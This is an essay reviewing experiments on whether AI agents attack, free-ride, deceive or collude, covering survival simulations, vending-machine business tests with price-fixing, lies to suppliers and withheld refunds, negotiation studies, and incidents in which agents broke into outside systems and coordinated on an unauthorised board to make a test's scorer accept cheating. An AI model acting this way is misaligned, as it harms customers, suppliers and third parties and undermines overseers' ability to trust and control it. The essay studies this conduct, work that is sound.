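METR's tests measure what AI agents can do, but not whether they would choose to take or trade. Since 2025, researchers have studied that choice by putting agents into simulated worlds and businesses. The agents run on language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text. Some of the best known are OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, whose versions include Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable.

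### Attacking for energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), Masumori and Ikegami put agents on a 30-by-30 grid. Each agent used energy over time, could collect more from sources, and died when it ran out. It could also give energy to a neighbour, or kill one and take its energy. The researchers explained these rules to the agents but did not tell them to survive.

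In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no way to find more. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave energy away in 83 per cent of trials. These percentages are all multiples of one sixth, so each model probably had only six trials. A model with a one-in-three chance of attacking in each trial would still make no attacks in six trials about 9 per cent of the time.

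Masumori and Ikegami's results do not support their conclusion that larger models are more aggressive. GPT-4.1, which is newer and generally more capable than GPT-4o, never attacked, and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The wording of the instructions made a big difference. Adding one sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attack rate from 83 to 17 per cent and Flash's to zero, while Pro's stayed at 50.

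The two agents could not have traded, because energy was the only good and both had the same amount. The instructions mentioned no cost or risk of attacking. An agent that cared only about energy would therefore have attacked every time, but five of the eight models never attacked. They may have had something like the dislike of violence on Carlsmith's list, or they may have played badly. In many trials, the two agents went on searching for energy together until both died.

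Another test casts doubt on whether the attackers had a survival instinct. The researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a strip of poison and warned them that stepping on the poison would kill them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had attacked its neighbour in half the earlier trials, headed into the poison every time.

In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026), agents used up energy by generating text and regained it by answering exam questions. In one version, they could also sabotage each other using little energy. They rarely did, even when told to maximise their own energy, though some gave the others self-serving advice. When their goal was to maximise the group's energy, they gave some of their own to revive agents that had run out, and a few ran out themselves as a result.

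The five models in that experiment were all small, and the larger ones used more energy than they gained. Size therefore didn't make an agent stronger in this world, and the results can't show whether stronger agents coerce more.

### Letting others pay

Some experiments test a milder kind of taking. Suppose four players have 10 points each, and whatever they put into a common pot is doubled and shared equally. If everyone contributes everything, each ends with 20. But if one player keeps his 10 while the others contribute theirs, he ends with 25 and each of the others ends with 15. He gains from what the others gave up, without using force or threats.

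*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) compared GPT-4o in games of this kind with o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. In mixed groups, o1 contributed less and earned more than GPT-4o. But groups with more copies of o1 earned less, partly because GPT-4o also contributed less after playing with o1 for a while. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that models built to reason were less cooperative.

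Newer reasoning models seem to respond more to how their partner behaves. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT cooperated about 91 per cent of the time with generous partners and about 18 per cent of the time with extortionate ones. In a game where cooperating was always the best choice, they cooperated every time. This fits Barnett's view that clever agents cooperate when it benefits them. But the models' partners could reward or punish them, which people could not do to an AI with a decisive strategic advantage.

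### Running a vending machine

Agents that run a business have more ways to cheat. *Vending-Bench* (2025) gave an agent a simulated vending machine to stock and manage. Early models failed mostly through confusion. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, and after about 18 simulated days it decided to close the business.

The start-up Andon Labs later released a harder version, which, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, simulates a full year and includes some suppliers who try to cheat the agent. Andon Labs also has a competitive version called the Arena, where several agents each run one machine and can email, trade with and pay one another.

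Claude Opus 4.6 made $8,017 in the harder version in early 2026, compared with $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $3,591 for GPT-5.2, according to BusinessDay. The website Claude World reports that Claude told a supplier it bought only from him while it was also buying from his competitors, and that it avoided paying refunds. In the Arena, it recruited all three rivals into an agreement to fix prices. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, so its conduct may partly reflect obedience.

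In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that it and its rivals all charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026), the others agreed and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Suppose three sellers charge $2.15 and each earns 65 cents a drink from a third of the customers. If one then charges $2.14 and every customer switches to it, it earns 64 cents a drink from all of them, almost three times as much in total. This sudden jump in returns from breaking the agreement comes from how customers choose and requires no extra ability.

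Only some of this conduct is coercion. An agent that keeps a refund it owes takes money by stealth. Price-fixing makes customers pay more, but they can still refuse to buy. Threats are closer to extortion. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 often threatened rivals with a price war if they charged less than the agreed price.

| Model | How well it did | How it behaved |
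|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Made $8,017 alone | Lied to suppliers, kept refunds and organised price-fixing |
| Opus 4.8 | Much worse than earlier Opus models | Fixed prices, but less often |
| Fable 5 | Worse than Opus 4.7 alone; behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena | Lied to a supplier and started price-fixing |
| GPT-5.5 | Ahead of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in the Arena | Never agreed to fix prices |
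| Opus 5 | Record average balance of $11,182 alone; second in the Arena | Invented rival quotes and broke 11 truces |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | First in the Arena, with about $7,400 | Proposed a minimum price and undercut it; broke two truces |

The figures for Opus 5's average balance and the July Arena come from the Japanese site TechFeed. The numbers of broken truces come from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, which also reports that Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs.

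Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 were successful and dishonest, while Opus 4.8 was more honest and earned less. But keeping refunds raises an agent's balance, so the balance is a poor measure of ability. Opus 4.8 also lost money for reasons unrelated to honesty. It left its machine mostly empty and sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did. The pattern also doesn't hold between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, since GPT-5.5 refused to collude and still finished ahead.

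Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports further business simulations in which price-fixing occurred in 9 of 12 runs with Fable 5 and 4 of 12 with Opus 4.8. If both models were equally likely to fix prices, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten.

Claude models before Opus 4.6 had often turned down collusion, so Opus 4.6 marked a noticeable change in behaviour. The change did not last, as Andon Labs found none of the earlier lies or attempts to control rivals in Opus 4.8. Differences in how Anthropic trained the models could explain both changes at least as well as a threshold of ability could.

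### Ethics and fear of getting caught

The models also gave different reasons for behaving well. When Sonnet 4.5 refused to fix prices, it wrote that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains. Opus 4.8 usually seemed to refuse in order to avoid the consequences. It turned down one deal as "risky and probably against the rules". In another case, it considered that rivals could report it, decided that the rules didn't forbid the deal, and went ahead.

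If these explanations are accurate, greater strength would probably weaken Opus 4.8's restraint more than Sonnet 4.5's, because Opus 4.8 holds back for fear of failing, and failure becomes less likely as a model gets stronger. But a model's written reasoning may not be the real cause of what it does.

Fable 5 was willing to lie and fix prices, but it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how detectable the behaviour is rather than how harmful. That would fit Byrnes's prediction that an AI would look for offences it could get away with, and would support Barnett's view that good enforcement can keep agents honest. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026), a review of such experiments, cites work in which only strict enforcement curbed collusion. It also notes that many of these experiments involved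 just two agents trading under fixed rules.

### Bargaining with a weaker model

More capable models can also get more without breaking any rules. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees, who each had $100 to spend. The agents made 186 deals in the market whose results counted. Anthropic also ran three experimental markets in parallel. In two of them, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the much more capable Opus 4.5.

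For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average price was about $20, so these differences were roughly 13 and 12 per cent. A broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku was the seller's agent and $65 when Opus was. Employees rated the deals as equally fair whichever model made them. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

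*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found a similar advantage in simulated supply chains. GPT-5.2 got a larger share of the gains from trade than the weaker GPT-5-mini, both as a buyer and as a seller, mainly by holding out longer. The deals still achieved nearly all the possible gains, so its advantage did little to reduce the total. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), larger models in Alibaba's Qwen family also got better deals.

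The pattern is weaker between models from different companies. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that general ability did not reliably predict which of two such models would gain more. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) put models in strong or weak positions in a house sale. The very small GPT-4.1-nano often got the best possible price as a seller, while GPT-4o-mini did poorly even from a strong position. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents worked out what the other side wanted but often failed to use that knowledge. Opening offers largely determined the final terms.

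In none of these experiments could an agent take the goods by force, so the results bear on coercion only indirectly, through W, the wealth an AI could get lawfully. If abler agents strike better bargains, W rises with ability, and an agent has more to lose by turning to force. No jump appeared in these results, but most of the comparisons involved only two levels of ability, too few to reveal one.

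### Attacks on outside systems

Some agents have attacked real computer systems while being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated the attack for METR and found that the agents had coordinated it over several days on an unauthorised message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Greenblatt says that about 1,200 agents used the board and that they were trying to make a test's scoring program accept their cheating.

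This is some evidence against Barnett's expectation that AIs will only gradually become able to act together. But these agents came from one company and had the same kind of task. AIs that owned separate property would have more to disagree about.

The UK government's AI Security Institute found 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI agents in cybersecurity tests with loose restrictions, according to *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026). *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the agents attacked real people and organisations. A few days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed incidents of its own, which it blamed on failures in its testing environments, according to *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026).

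A later case shows how much the task can matter. In October 2026, the research company Trajectory Labs told agents to get the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist. It repeatedly told them never to stop or give up, but did not tell them to attack anyone. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), about 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, which runs the relevant mathematics test. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

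Epoch AI then gave the agents a way to write to its staff. In three hours they sent 487 messages, but they also made more than 200 attempts to get at records of the test. The answers they wanted didn't exist, so they couldn't have got them by asking or by taking. Since the agents risked little by breaking the rules and couldn't gain anything by following them, the case is weak evidence of how an agent would act if it could get most of what it wanted honestly.

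### An agent with something to lose

None of these agents owned anything it could keep after its test, so an agent caught cheating had no savings or years-old business to lose, as it might if AIs had legal rights. Each agent was also pursuing a goal that someone else had given it. These tests can show that present models sometimes deceive or break into systems to complete a task, but they are weak evidence about how an AI would weigh its own wealth against the risks of war.

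Many agents also knew or suspected they were in a simulation. Fable 5 once reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were not real. But GPT-4o attacked less often when told it was in a game. So researchers can't correct for this by assuming that agents always behave worse in simulations than in real life.

A better experiment would let an agent build up computing time over several months and spend it on a goal it already had. Researchers would then offer it a chance to seize everyone else's computing time, with stated odds of success. They could see whether the agent demanded better odds when it already held more, as the 100-unit example predicts, and whether more capable models switched to force at different odds. If a model believed the offer was real and refused to attack even when sure to win, it would be showing restraint that does not depend on fear.
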